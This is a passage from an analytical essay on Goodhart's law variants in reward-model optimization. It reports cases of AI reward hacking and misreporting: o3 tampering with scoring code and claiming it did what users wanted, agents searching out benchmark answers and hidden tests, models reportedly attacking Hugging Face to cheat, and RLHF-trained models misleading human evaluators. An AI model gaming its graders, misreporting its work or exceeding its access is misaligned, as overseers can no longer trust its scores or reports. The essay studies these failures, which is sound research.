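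| No model of the grader | A habit that training reinforced, such as agreeing with the user | The policy may do harm, but it isn't responding to the measure |
| A model of the grader | The policy seeks a high score by whatever route works, as in the cobra effects | The policy scores well for as long as this serves its goal, as in a treacherous turn |

A policy should therefore count as an adversary only if it uses a model of the grader to pursue something other than the designer's goal, such as the score itself. It doesn't need malicious instructions. For example, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies models that exploit gaps in regulations because this maximizes their reward, without anyone telling them to.

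*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes the gap between true and measured quality to the proxy, not to the optimizer's intent. This is right about where the gap comes from, but what the policy represents affects how it responds to a gap it has not encountered before. If a developer replaces the grader and tells the policy how the new one works, a policy that exploited the old grader out of habit should keep behaving the same way until further training removes the habit, while a policy that seeks a high score should immediately start looking for the new grader's weaknesses.

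A policy with a model of the grader may also be able to make grading harder. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", the agent shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers. In the "Campbell regime", it also produces outputs that are harder to assess accurately. Improving the evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime but might be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, if a capable agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the designer improves it. The paper presents this as a conjecture.

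It is hard to tell whether a policy pursues only the score or has a further goal. The two kinds of policy should behave differently when the score no longer matters, for instance when nobody is grading. But a policy that had only learned different habits for test-like and ordinary prompts would also change its behaviour, and a policy with a further goal has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects that the developer is still watching.

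## Policies that exploit their graders

Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to show adversarial Goodhart, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller. Both policies' goal scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and goal. They thought later systems might be able to manipulate the proxy, and warned that their fitted curves might then no longer hold. Newer models have done things that look like manipulation, although trial and error explains many of them equally well.

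Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they act on: surface features of a response, reasoning that the grader doesn't check, the grader's biases, or the environment where grading takes place. They expect policies to move through these levels as they become more capable. But an exploit's level is weak evidence of what the policy knows. The survey puts camera-angle tricks at the last level, though the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball probably found its trick by accident. A policy counts as an adversary only if it uses a model of the grader to pursue something other than the designer's goal.

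### Trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to exploit a flaw in its grader if some of its responses trigger the flaw by chance. Suppose one response in 1,000 triggers a flaw that raises its score. A short training run of 15,000 responses will include about 15 of these. Each time, the algorithm makes similar responses more probable, so they appear more often later in the run. If only one response in a billion would trigger a flaw, the policy will probably never trigger it unless easier exploits lead up to it.

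A well-known early example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximizing its score. It went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. As METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted something else.

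Language models can pick up habits in the same way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" persona. It happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and models trained against it began to mention them more. OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, which also acquired the habit, though none of these models needed to know that a reward model favoured goblins.

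The experiments by Tiwari and colleagues allow a rough comparison between searching for exploits with knowledge of the grader and without it. The researchers used the reward model's gradients, which require access to its weights, to find strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The most effective strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The policy they trained learned only from the scores of its own responses, yet it exploited the Qwen reward model, which had withstood the researchers' search. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had to leave the faulty solution in place, whereas the policy could avoid writing a solution at all. Tiwari and colleagues write that training finds such exploits "without adversarial intent", and their results are consistent with this.

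Researchers sometimes describe this kind of result as more strategic than the evidence supports. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in the response, not on whether the answer was correct. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk call this "strategic abstention" and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward.

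The proof assumes that a response can have the same length, citations and jargon with or without an answer. The reward is then also the same, so not answering is optimal only in the sense that it doesn't lower the reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about 2 points less than the average response late in training, but this is because it is short. At the end of a long essay, those two words would add to the length like any others.

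A simpler explanation is that many responses probably ran out of room before they reached the answer. The instructions told the model to put its answer last, and the training logs show that responses grew from an average of 136 tokens to the limit of 256. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but responses at the limit contained only about 190. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. They also ran the training only once. Under either explanation, the policy was producing more of what the reward formula counted, and it didn't need a model of the grader to do that.

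### Convincing people without being right

A reward model shares some weaknesses with the people whose judgements it learned from. A policy that exploits those weaknesses may therefore mislead people too, even if no person judges its responses during training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of such arguments, and the other from general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

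In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two simplest tests available. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited people to judge responses from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness barely improved.

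| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. This is a problem for developers who use fresh human judgements to tell when the goal has stopped improving, because hurried judges' approval may keep rising after that point.

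Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong responses misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it depends on only ten evaluators.

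The trained model's wrong answers were more persuasive. Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes irrelevant, and its argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

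Training rewarded programs that handled simple inputs, which are also the inputs people tend to test. The model therefore didn't need to predict people's tests to exploit them, though Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to do so. The reward also ignored readability, so the code could become harder to read without losing reward.

The researchers call the effect "unintended" sophistry, meaning that the developers did not intend it. Their closest evidence about whether the model intended it comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model in this study, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its wrong answers as deceptive, or the probe may not transfer between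 models. On this evidence, the case is ordinary search over a flawed proxy. It would be adversarial if the model chose its arguments by predicting what a hurried reader would overlook, which the experiment did not test.

### Frontier models that game tests

The evidence that a policy has a model of its grader is much stronger in tests by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In 2025 it found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes sought impossibly high scores by tampering with the scoring code or finding the stored answers. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it eventually did so in every run. These figures may be too low, because METR used two methods to find suspicious runs and each missed cases that the other caught.

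On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which may have made exploits easier to find or more likely to come to mind. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and o3 worked on them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

In one run, o3 was asked to write a fast program and submitted one that looked for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. If the program found no such answer, it did the real calculation. A comment in the code explained this arrangement. o3 almost certainly had to represent the scorer in some way to write a program that behaves differently when a scorer is present.

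When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered no all 10 times. This shows that o3 could recognize the conflict when asked, but not that it was considering the user's intention when it made the plan. After exploits on some other tasks, o3 reliably claimed to have done what the user wanted.

METR also varied the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned an exploit in 16 runs with the original instructions, 16 when asked not to cheat, 14 when asked not to reward hack, and 19 when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. It still planned one in 14 runs when asked to avoid shortcuts because scientists would use the results in Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. METR expects that o3 could tell the Alzheimer's scenario was contrived, so it might behave differently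 if it believed the stakes were real.

People who took METR's tests also understood what the designers wanted and had a financial incentive to score highly. METR knows of only one person who exploited a task the way the models did, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### Score-seeking or habit

These results don't show whether o3 was seeking a high score or repeating behaviour that training had reinforced. Its scores in METR's tests earned it no reward, so both explanations depend on something it learned earlier. Changing the consequences of an exploit is one way to distinguish them. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs a course on AI safety, o3 exploited a RE-Bench task in 10 of 10 runs, and clarifying the rules did not help. After the project's author added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 exploited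 the task in 3 of 10 runs.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. A policy that seeks a high score should respond to a threat of disqualification, since a disqualified run presumably scores nothing. But the threat may have worked only because it stated the user's wishes more forcefully. The project also tested only one sentence on one task, and used a language model to judge which runs were exploits.

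A more direct method is to change what the policy believes about its grader. According to Rogero, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading algorithm prefer, then tested it when the grader and human instructions conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed. A habit should not change when the policy learns something new about the grader, so this is the best evidence here that o3 seeks a high score. It isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning may have changed more than o3's beliefs.

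Some of o3's behaviour looks more like habit. In one coding task, it often tried to read an answer key that did not exist. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training may have instilled the behaviour, but was unsure whether the attempts were cheating.

In the runs where o3 built its plan around the scorer, it probably meets the criterion for an adversary. It resembles the breeders in the cobra story, who pursued the bounty itself. Its behavior in these runs can be explained without assuming that it wanted a high score for some further purpose. It also described its exploits openly, in its output and in the private reasoning that OpenAI let METR check. An agent that wanted high scores for some hidden purpose would have reason to be more discreet.

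### Agents that investigate their grading

By 2026, some agents were looking for information about their grading that nobody had given them. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the answers and tried to decode them. Two of these attempts succeeded and 16 failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests. Rogero also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

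To identify a particular benchmark or find a particular set of tests, an agent has to work out facts about its grader during the run, even if training reinforced a general tendency to look for answers or tests. These cases are therefore clearer evidence than o3's runs that an agent has a model of its grader, because o3 could often see the scoring function directly.

It is less clear whether the agents were pursuing something other than the designer's goal. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman takes as a sign that models often regard their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. That view is sometimes reasonable. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful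 solutions came from retrieving a known fix instead of working one out. A programmer who looked up an existing fix at work would normally be doing her job well. An agent that doesn't know the test is meant to measure independent problem-solving may be doing what it thinks the user wants, in which case it is not an adversary by the criterion above.

### Does exploitation increase with capability?

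The comparisons that Rogero collects give mixed results on whether more capable models exploit their graders more. They might be expected to if exploiting a grader depends on understanding it. In Cursor's report and the benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally exploited tests more often, but OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in Cursor's report and Anthropic's Claude models were an exception in ImpossibleBench. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less exploitation by more capable models.

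A more capable model may be better at finding exploits but need them less often, because it can solve more tasks honestly. In line with this, Thaman found that models that did not exploit the grader on the standard version of a task sometimes did so on a harder version. A developer who tests a model only on tasks it can solve may therefore greatly underestimate how often it will exploit its grader.

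## Attributing a reward-model failure to one variant

If a reward model gives high scores to a policy's poor responses, the right remedy depends on which variant is responsible. In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to overoptimization and attributed parts of each curve to different variants. The curves predict well how far the policy achieves the goal, but the attribution is much less certain because several variants can produce the same curve. Tests on the responses distinguish the variants better.

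### The experiment and its two curves

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked R, the policy's average gold score relative to the base policy's.

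With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, α is the initial slope and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.01 after about 430 draws. Halving β would double the peak score and move the peak to about 1.7 billion draws, more than anyone would take in practice.

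Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α worked for every proxy size.

### From terms to variants

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to the regressional variant. They attribute β mostly to the extremal variant, because optimization moves responses away from the ones the proxy was trained on. They expect causal effects to look like regressional ones and expect no adversarial effects.

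A reader of Gao and colleagues' online summary doubted that the effects would separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that independent noise meeting their assumptions could be separated cleanly, but that the rest was "a bit blurry".

Even the effect of noise is hard to isolate. After the experiments, they rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible. This shrinks a noisy score, which removes the regressional gap. In the earlier best-of-100 example, where the goal and the error each have a variance of 1, it would multiply the score by about 0.42. The winner would then score 1.5 on average and have a goal value of 1.77, so noise alone would leave the proxy slightly below the goal. They also rescaled the gold scores separately, so a difference in slopes may partly be a difference in units.

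For best-of-n, a better comparison for α is the slope that selecting on the gold score itself would give. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards are normally distributed, even perfect selection gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations. Over the range of these experiments, that is about 1.3 standard deviations per unit of d. In the normal model, α divided by 1.3 is roughly the correlation between proxy and goal, regardless of the proxy's scale.

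In reinforcement learning, α is the value of R at d = 1. It isn't a slope, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at d = 0. Its value depends on the unit of KL divergence, and measuring in bits instead of nats would raise the ratio α/β by 0.18 without changing the curve. The amount of regressional Goodhart shouldn't depend on the unit.

### What else could bend the curve

Normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score fell, even if the goal isn't normally distributed. If the error is independent of the goal and has a log-concave density, such as a normal or exponential one, the average goal value never falls as the proxy score rises.

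The remaining explanations are the extremal one, heavy-tailed errors, and errors that depend on the goal. Yano and colleagues give an example of the last, in which incorrect answers have more variable scores than correct ones. One could still call their case extremal, since the relationship between the proxy and the goal reverses at high scores, but this can happen without any response leaving the range the proxy was trained on.

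Best-of-n only picks from responses that the base policy generated. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompt and about three in the top 60,000th. The proxy was trained on very few responses like the winners, though the winners come from the same source as the training responses. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the base policy, so the extremal explanation is more convincing for reinforcement learning.

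The fitted curves don't separate causal effects either. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal variant. A reward model that favours length could fail in both ways at once, and the gold score would show only the combined effect.

The setup also hides errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. In the online discussion, Gao and colleagues distinguish three gaps: between training and later use, between the labels and what the reward model learned from them, and between the labels and what people intend. Their experiment covers the first two. They think most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do plausibly lies in the third. If a persuasive wrong answer would fool human judges, and the gold model had learned to score such answers highly, the experiment would count that answer as a success.

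### Later experiments

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold score each proxy reached was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). Doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 would raise √(log M) by less than 3%.

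For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M). The experiment also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. More varied prompts may account for much of the improvement.

Their theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards and an ideal proxy, which assigns each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy raises the gold reward until the information in the comparisons runs out, after which it levels off but doesn't fall. Although they don't emphasize it, this means a shortage of data can explain a plateau, but a decline requires a reward model that incorrectly estimates expected gold reward from its data.

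The same mathematics limits how far the gold score can fall. If gold scores are normally distributed under the base policy, no policy's average gold score can be more than √2·d standard deviations below the base policy's average. Both 2022 formulas predict a larger drop than this once d is large enough, so neither can hold for all d.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides evidence for the extremal explanation. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves repeatedly labelling the current policy's responses and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues had predicted this would reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, again using a larger reward model in place of human labellers.

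In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was smaller. Training on the labels from all rounds gave the best results, but it also used more data. The version trained only on the latest labels is a better test of the extremal explanation because it kept the amount of data fixed. It also improved substantially on the first round, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number.

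Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. The distributions were most similar when the policy's responses resembled the reward model's training data, and they diverged again as the responses moved away from that data. One would expect this pattern from an extremal failure. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds, but the experiment didn't show whether the remainder was regressional.

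### Does the goal still rise with the proxy?

Suppose a company trains a help-desk assistant against a reward model, using the model's score as a proxy for the goal, response quality. Experts rate samples of the responses for quality. Zero on both scales is the base policy's average. Halfway through training, the average proxy score is 2.0 and the average quality rating is 1.2. At the end, they are 4.0 and 0.6. The tests below should help explain the final gap of 3.4 points.

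The company first samples 10,000 responses from the base policy and has experts rate some at each score. If the proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 38 of the responses score above 4. Suppose quality rises by 0.6 for every proxy point up to 4. A policy that only reweighted the base policy's responses by score would then have an average quality of 2.4 at an average score of 4.0. Regression accounts for this gap. It also accounts for the whole gap halfway through training, since 0.6 times 2.0 is 1.2.

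The trained policy's responses are worth 1.8 points less than base responses with the same scores. Neither noise nor heavy tails in the base policy's scores can explain this, because both would affect the base responses too.

If quality had instead levelled off or fallen among the base responses, best-of-n would have had the same problem. *Whether or Where?* shows that the result of best-of-n depends only on the average goal value at each rank, so one rated pool gives the result for every n up to the pool's size. An extra draw helps mainly if quality is still rising with rank around the top 1/n of responses. The shape of the curve alone is less informative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four possibilities from earlier work: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

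Tracking the correlation between proxy and goal during training is a poor substitute for this test. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with legal questions, the correlation stayed near zero while the proxy score rose. But the untrained model did no better than chance on the questions, so there may have been no relationship for training to break.

### Do fresh labels repair the score?

The company next has experts compare responses from the trained policy with responses from the base policy, and retrains the reward model on these comparisons as well. Each pair needs one response from each policy, because if the experts compared trained-policy responses only with one another, the new model could overrate all of them by the same amount.

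Suppose the new model predicts an average quality of 0.7 for further responses from the trained policy, close to the true 0.6. Then the old model lacked information that experts could provide. This fits an extremal failure, but it also fits a causal one, because experts would notice padding and mark it down. Fresh labels therefore can't separate these two variants.

Comparing two groups' judgements of the same pairs can reveal faulty labels. Suppose a model retrained on the judgements of the company's usual, hurried annotators predicts 1.5. Collecting more of their labels would then leave half of the 1.8-point error, and no experiment that treats those annotators as the gold standard would detect it.

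### Does editing one feature move the score but not the quality?

The trained assistant ends 90% of its responses with a summary, compared with 10% for the base policy. Adding a summary to an otherwise identical response raises its score by 1.5 points but lowers the experts' rating by 0.1. At 0.6 quality points per proxy point, the higher score should correspond to a 0.9-point gain in quality, so each summary adds 1.0 point to the gap between expected and actual quality. Summaries appear in 80 percentage points more of the trained assistant's responses, so they account for 0.8 points of the 1.8-point shortfall.

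The assistant has also started to claim falsely, in 10% of its responses, that it has checked the customer's account. Suppose adding such a claim raises the score by 1.5 and lowers quality by 1.1. By the same calculation, these claims explain another 0.2 points.

This test is more useful if it also includes edits that should change the score. Besides rephrasing mathematical solutions, Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into them. Rephrasing had hardly changed the Qwen model's scores. The false assumptions greatly lowered its scores for some solutions but barely changed them for many others. The model would have looked sound to a developer who tested only for sensitivity to style.

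The same approach works for changes to a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a revised prompt raised a measure of how well a model's explanations matched the reference from 23.1% to 80.0%. It did so by copying the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

Editing a response can show that the reward model reacts to a feature for the wrong reason, but not that the policy exploited it. Exploitation also requires that the feature became more common than reweighting the base policy's responses would make it.

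### Does the failure depend on what the policy knows about the grader?

The company can change what the assistant believes about its grader while keeping the customer's request the same. When it tells the assistant that the grader ignores summaries, 89% of responses still include a summary. This looks like a habit that training reinforced.

The false claims, by contrast, appear in 1% of responses when the company says that the grader can see a log of the assistant's actions, and in 18% when it says that the grader sees only the text. The customer wants the truth in both cases, so a difference this large suggests that the assistant is using information about the grader to get a higher score.

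The mention of a log might also remind the assistant to be careful. The company could check this by mentioning a log that the grader doesn't see. If false claims became just as rare, the reminder would be the better explanation. If the policy also makes its outputs harder to assess, as *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* conjectures, the expert ratings behind all of these tests could become unreliable too.

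### Dividing the gap

If the check rules out the reminder, the company can divide the 3.4-point gap as follows.

| Variant | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Base responses that score 4.0 have an average quality of 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Causal | Added summaries raise the score but not the quality | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | False claims depend on what the grader can see | 0.2 |
| Extremal | The remaining error, which fresh expert labels largely repair | 0.8 |

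The extremal figure is the least certain, because it includes the effect of any spurious feature that the company didn't think to edit. It would be more credible if the remaining error were concentrated in responses that the base policy would almost never write. The calculation also assumes that the effects are additive, which would be wrong if, say, a summary raised the score more in a response that also contained a false claim.

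The false claims could also go in the causal row, since adding one raises the score without improving the response. They are listed separately because their frequency can change without further training. If the assistant became convinced that its grader saw only the text, false claims would rise from 10% to 18% of responses, and their contribution would rise from 0.2 points to about 0.4.

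## Whether the categories overlap or leave something out

In the help-desk example, the false claims could be classified as either the causal or the adversarial variant, which suggests that the categories overlap. The categories may also be incomplete, in which case a designer could check for all four variants and still miss a failure.

### One flaw can produce several variants

The answer-length example from Gao and colleagues fits both the extremal and causal variants. They also call the causal variant a generalization of the regressional one, because noise has no causal relation to the signal but is correlated with the sum of the two. For example, if the proxy is M = G + ξ, a larger error ξ raises M without raising the goal G.

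This describes the flaw in the proxy, but the variants also differ in how the designer uses the proxy. In the earlier length model, keeping the longest responses led to a regressional shortfall and padding arbitrary ones led to a causal failure, even though the proxy was equally flawed in both cases.

Mateusz also blurs this distinction by mapping the regressional variant onto cases where an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target, which sounds more like the causal variant. He argues that the noise can't be an independent random variable, because nothing in a causal diagram can affect such a variable. But selection doesn't need to affect the noise, because keeping the highest scores makes large errors common among the outcomes kept even though no individual error changes.

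Some cases are hard to classify because the description leaves out how the proxy rose. One reader applied the taxonomy to people who treat agreement as a sign that they are right, and asked what goes wrong when such a person gains power and others agree with her more. The reader classed this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. Each answer fits a different story, and all three stories could be true of the same person. If her subordinates flatter her to get promoted, the failure is adversarial. If she seeks a higher position to win more arguments, it is causal. If she keeps whichever of her past opinions met with the most agreement, she will tend to keep those she voiced when she was powerful, which is regressional.

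The regressional and extremal variants can occur together, although another reader thought they exclude each other because a proxy can't both fail immediately and keep working for a while. A regressional shortfall doesn't stop the goal from rising, so it can be present from the start and an extremal failure can add to it later. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the variants often occur together but still think each is worth defining separately.

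### Is the adversarial variant a separate mechanism?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it is hard to prove the categories neither overlap nor leave gaps, because they are defined in such different terms. The regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions, while the definition of the adversarial variant refers to agents.

Manheim claims that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure with another cause, which offers a way to resolve the overlap between the categories. His list of single-agent failures, which he calls complete, contains the regressional variant, the two kinds of extremal failure and the causal variant. On this view, "adversarial" refers to who caused a failure, and the other names refer to how it happened. The earlier examples fit this arrangement well.

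| Mechanism | The designer causes it | Another agent causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A developer picks the highest of 100 noisy scores | An opponent shows the victim only noisily measured cases |
| Extremal | A scout selects Robert Wadlow for his height | A scout on a bonus searches the world for the tallest men |
| Causal | A team gives its players high heels | Breeders raise cobras for the bounty |

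*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) supports part of this view. It treats a person's response to a decision rule as an intervention on her own features. A rule encourages improvement if these interventions raise the quality it is meant to predict, on average over everyone. Otherwise it encourages gaming. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond to the rule will improve if contributing makes people more skilled, but they will only look better if skill leads people to contribute and not the reverse.

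Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure. Someone who could always find such a rule, or show that none exists, could use the answers to work out which variables cause which.

You can't tell from the causal diagram alone whether people will game a rule. In an example from the paper, a feature X raises quality Y, and Y raises a second feature Z. X could be practice, Y skill and Z a test score. Suppose an employer rewards only the test score, which has no effect on skill. If practice doesn't make it easier to raise the score by other means, applicants will raise only the score. But suppose that raising the score by one point takes 1 unit of effort on its own, while one unit of practice takes 0.5 and lets applicants gain that point with no further effort. Applicants will then do both, and their skill will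 rise by one unit.

So whenever an agent intervenes to raise a proxy without raising the goal, the failure is both adversarial and causal. The argument doesn't cover agents who only select, such as the scout on a bonus, because they don't change anyone's features.

Manheim's claim doesn't hold for one of his own cases, in which an opponent intercepts a victim's output and changes it. The victim may have had a perfect proxy and chosen the best possible output, in which case none of the single-agent failures has occurred. One could call this sabotage that has nothing to do with Goodhart's law, but then it doesn't belong on his list.

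Even if the adversarial variant isn't a separate mechanism, it is a useful category, because a strategic agent may change its behaviour as soon as it learns something new about the measure.

### Goals that the proxy omits

The best-developed candidate for a fifth variant is a proxy that leaves out some of what the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources. The designer's utility increases with every attribute, but the machine she builds maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them.

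One example is a system that recommends content. The designers' utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table shows a path the system could take from a starting point with high diversity and well-being.

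| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the peak with what they call sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of resources spent on it. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so moving resources from well-being to revenue increases utility. Midway, all four attributes have a sensitivity of 0.1. After that, the system takes resources from attributes with a higher sensitivity than the ones it is increasing.

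Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. This may not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster, based on the set of achievable states whose utility is at least some level u. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses. If the set is unbounded for some u, the machine can maximize some incomplete proxy without permanently pushing utility below u.

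The paper presents the recommender as an example of the second theorem, but it doesn't quite fit. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, whereas a negative value also has a positive square and so uses them up. A better example has revenue r and well-being w, with utility r + w and the constraint

e^r + e^w ≤ 2.

Utility is highest, at 0, when r and w are both 0. Revenue can't exceed 0.69 however low well-being falls, so maximizing revenue lowers utility to −9.3 if well-being can fall to −10, and to −99.3 if it can fall to −100. Utility falls because each further point of well-being the machine gives up adds less revenue. If the constraint were r + w ≤ 2 instead, each point given up would add a full point of revenue, and the machine could keep trading one for the other indefinitely without lowering utility.

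The second half of the paper covers possible ways to avoid this. If the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but it would have to protect attributes that nobody has told it about. The designer could instead keep revising the proxy, but if the machine ruins omitted attributes for a negligible gain, her only safe choice is to switch it off at once. A third theorem therefore assumes that the machine wastes nothing, and shows that small improvements in the proxy also improve utility if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include at first, but the designer has to intervene midway, so she must be able to react faster than the system changes the world. If the machine also holds the omitted attributes constant and the proxy always contains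 the most and least sensitive attributes, repeated revision converges to the best possible state.

Gao and colleagues compare this model to the extremal variant. The comparison fits if the designer has seen only states near the start, where the proxy and utility rise together. The failure is causal if the machine lowers well-being by trying to raise revenue. It could also arise by selection, if someone picked the site with the highest revenue from many that all use their resources fully. Omission is therefore better seen as a flaw that can lead to more than one variant. The model's main contribution is an explanation of why the goal falls. In the simple length model, padding a response left its quality unchanged, but here gains in the proxy eventually do more harm than good.

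### Other candidates for a fifth variant

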